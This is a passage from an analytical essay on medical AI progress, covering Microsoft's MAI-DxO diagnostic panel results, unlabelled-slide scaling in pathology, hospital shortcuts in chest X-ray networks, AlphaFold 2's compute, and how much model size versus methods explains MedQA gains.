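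Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests and one argues against the leading theory. A fourth questions expensive tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, named an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered brain scans and reached a wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. MAI-DxO's questions covered hand sanitizer before it ordered any tests, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

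The model's weights stay the same, so the difference between the columns below comes from how its work is organized. The o3 figures are from the 2025 preprint. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) and Inc. Russia report the others, which come from an October 2026 study in *Science*.

| Model, on the 304 journal cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
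|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

MAI-DxO helped the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with MAI-DxO still did worse than GPT-5 alone. For o3, the gain in accuracy was too small to be statistically significant, but the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Running several panels and combining their answers raised o3's accuracy to 85.5 percent, with an average test cost of $7,184. With GPT-5, MAI-DxO saved about $3,000 per case.

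Newer models did not always do better on their own. GPT-5 barely improved on o3, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than either with the short standard prompt. With MAI-DxO, however, GPT-5.5 reached the highest score in the table. In this case, therefore, how Microsoft used the model mattered more than which recent OpenAI model it used.

In 2025, Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, based on a comparison with 21 generalists who solved 19.9 percent of the cases they tried. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had kept the physicians from using textbooks and other resources. In the *Science* study, doctors scored 22 percent without reference material and 36 percent with it, according to Tabletowo's *Czy AI zastąpi lekarzy?* MAI-DxO scored 83 percent, so its accuracy fell from four times the doctors' to a little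 over twice, mainly because the doctors could look things up.

Even that comparison leaves out the people who would normally handle such cases. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists and medical teams did not take part. Microsoft acknowledges in its preprint that a generalist would refer many of these patients, and that expecting one doctor to master the full range of cases is unrealistic.

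The study also used 325 cases from emergency department records. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3 percent correctly and doctors 46.8 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On these cases, organization added almost nothing to the scores of GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. A Microsoft spokesperson told reporters that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score.

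Errors in the records may limit scores to well below 100 percent. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the official diagnosis in 13, or 18 percent. If the unreviewed cases contain serious errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only a little over 80 percent on them. GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent, so some of the corrections were probably minor.

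Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Every patient in the journal cases has a serious disease, so the preprint's test could not measure how often the system would diagnose illness in healthy people. All the exchanges are in writing, and some test results are invented. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care.

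Inc. Russia reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, expects models in this field to improve tenfold in 24 to 36 months. That would be a doubling every 7 to 11 months, close to Pearl's rate. On this test, a tenfold improvement could only mean that errors fall from 17 percent to 1.7 percent.

### Medical images

In medical imaging, a shortage of varied, correctly labelled data often limits progress before computing power does. Language models can learn from published text, but somebody has to collect scans from hospitals, protect patients' privacy and usually pay specialists to label the images.

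Pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, has partly avoided the need for labelled slides. In 2024, Richard Chen and colleagues published UNI, a model that learns general features from unlabelled slides and needs labels only for the final task. They trained versions of it on collections of about 1,400, 21,000 and 100,000 slides. On a test with 43 types of cancer, accuracy rose by about four points from the smallest collection to the middle one, and by nearly four more from the middle one to the largest.

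Training on about 70 times as many slides raised the score by roughly eight points, even though the slides had no labels. The score was still rising as more slides were added, but a hospital can't get more slides by renting more chips.

A network can also do worse at hospitals it wasn't trained on. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Given a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it, the network ranked the one with pneumonia higher 93 percent of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 82 percent of the time on X-rays from a third.

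The network could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. About a third of the patients in one system's images had pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent in the other's, so recognizing the source was a shortcut that helped only in training. A larger network trained on the same images could learn the same shortcut. Training on data from more hospitals is a better remedy, which depends on agreements between institutions.

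### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, shows how much a new method can achieve without record computing power. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that are not yet public, AlphaFold 2's typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group.

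DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores, or 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips, for about 11 days. Each chip can perform up to 123 trillion operations a second, so the upper limit is:

64 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the maximum speed, which gives about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3, from the same year, used about 100 times as much compute.

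The program also depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories had deposited measured structures since 1971. By then it held about 170,000. Rival groups could use the same archive, so the data alone can't explain DeepMind's lead. Its researchers had designed a network that compares related proteins from different species and models the distances between parts of the molecule. An academic team later rebuilt the program as OpenFold and found that it still learned surprisingly well from a much smaller set of structures.

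Few medical problems have an archive like the one for protein structures. Predicted structures are also unusually easy to check, because a laboratory can measure the right answer. But the record of drug development shows that a better structure isn't enough to predict whether a drug will work in patients.

### How much each cause explains

For one family of models, we can use Google's results to roughly estimate how much different changes raised scores. The MedQA score rose 41.9 points from the smallest PaLM to Flan-PaLM's record. The share credited to each change depends on whether one counts the larger size or the instruction training first.

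| Cause | Size counted first | Instruction training counted first |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, trained with more compute | 33.2 points (79%) | 24.9 points (59%) |
| Instruction training | 1.4 points (3%) | 9.7 points (23%) |
| Voting over 11 answers | 7.3 points (17%) | 7.3 points (17%) |

Computing power therefore accounts for most of the rise within this family. The 21-point gain from Flan-PaLM to GPT-4 is harder to explain, because OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's training compute nor its data. With five examples and no voting, Flan-PaLM scored 60.3 percent and GPT-4 scored 81.4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times that of the largest PaLM. If the odds of a right answer kept rising with compute as they did between Google's two larger models, compute would account for 12 to 15 of the 21 points. The rest would have to come from better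 methods and data, or from leaked questions. This estimate applies a trend from Google's models to an OpenAI model, so it could easily be several points off.

The case for software is stronger for the gains after GPT-4. With simple prompts, o1-preview scored about 15 points higher than GPT-4, and Medprompt closed nearly nine points of that gap by prompting GPT-4 differently, without any new training. No public study shows how much of the remaining six-point gap came from reasoning training, better data or more compute. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of better chips, which affect scores only by making a given amount of compute cheaper.

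The results for language models probably don't apply to small medical models. Some of the largest software gains, such as those from the transformer, grow with the size of the training run. Hospital and university models trained with little compute have therefore probably gained less from them, but nobody has measured this on medical tasks. Researchers could test it directly by training old and new designs on the same scans with several amounts of compute, then scoring them on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.
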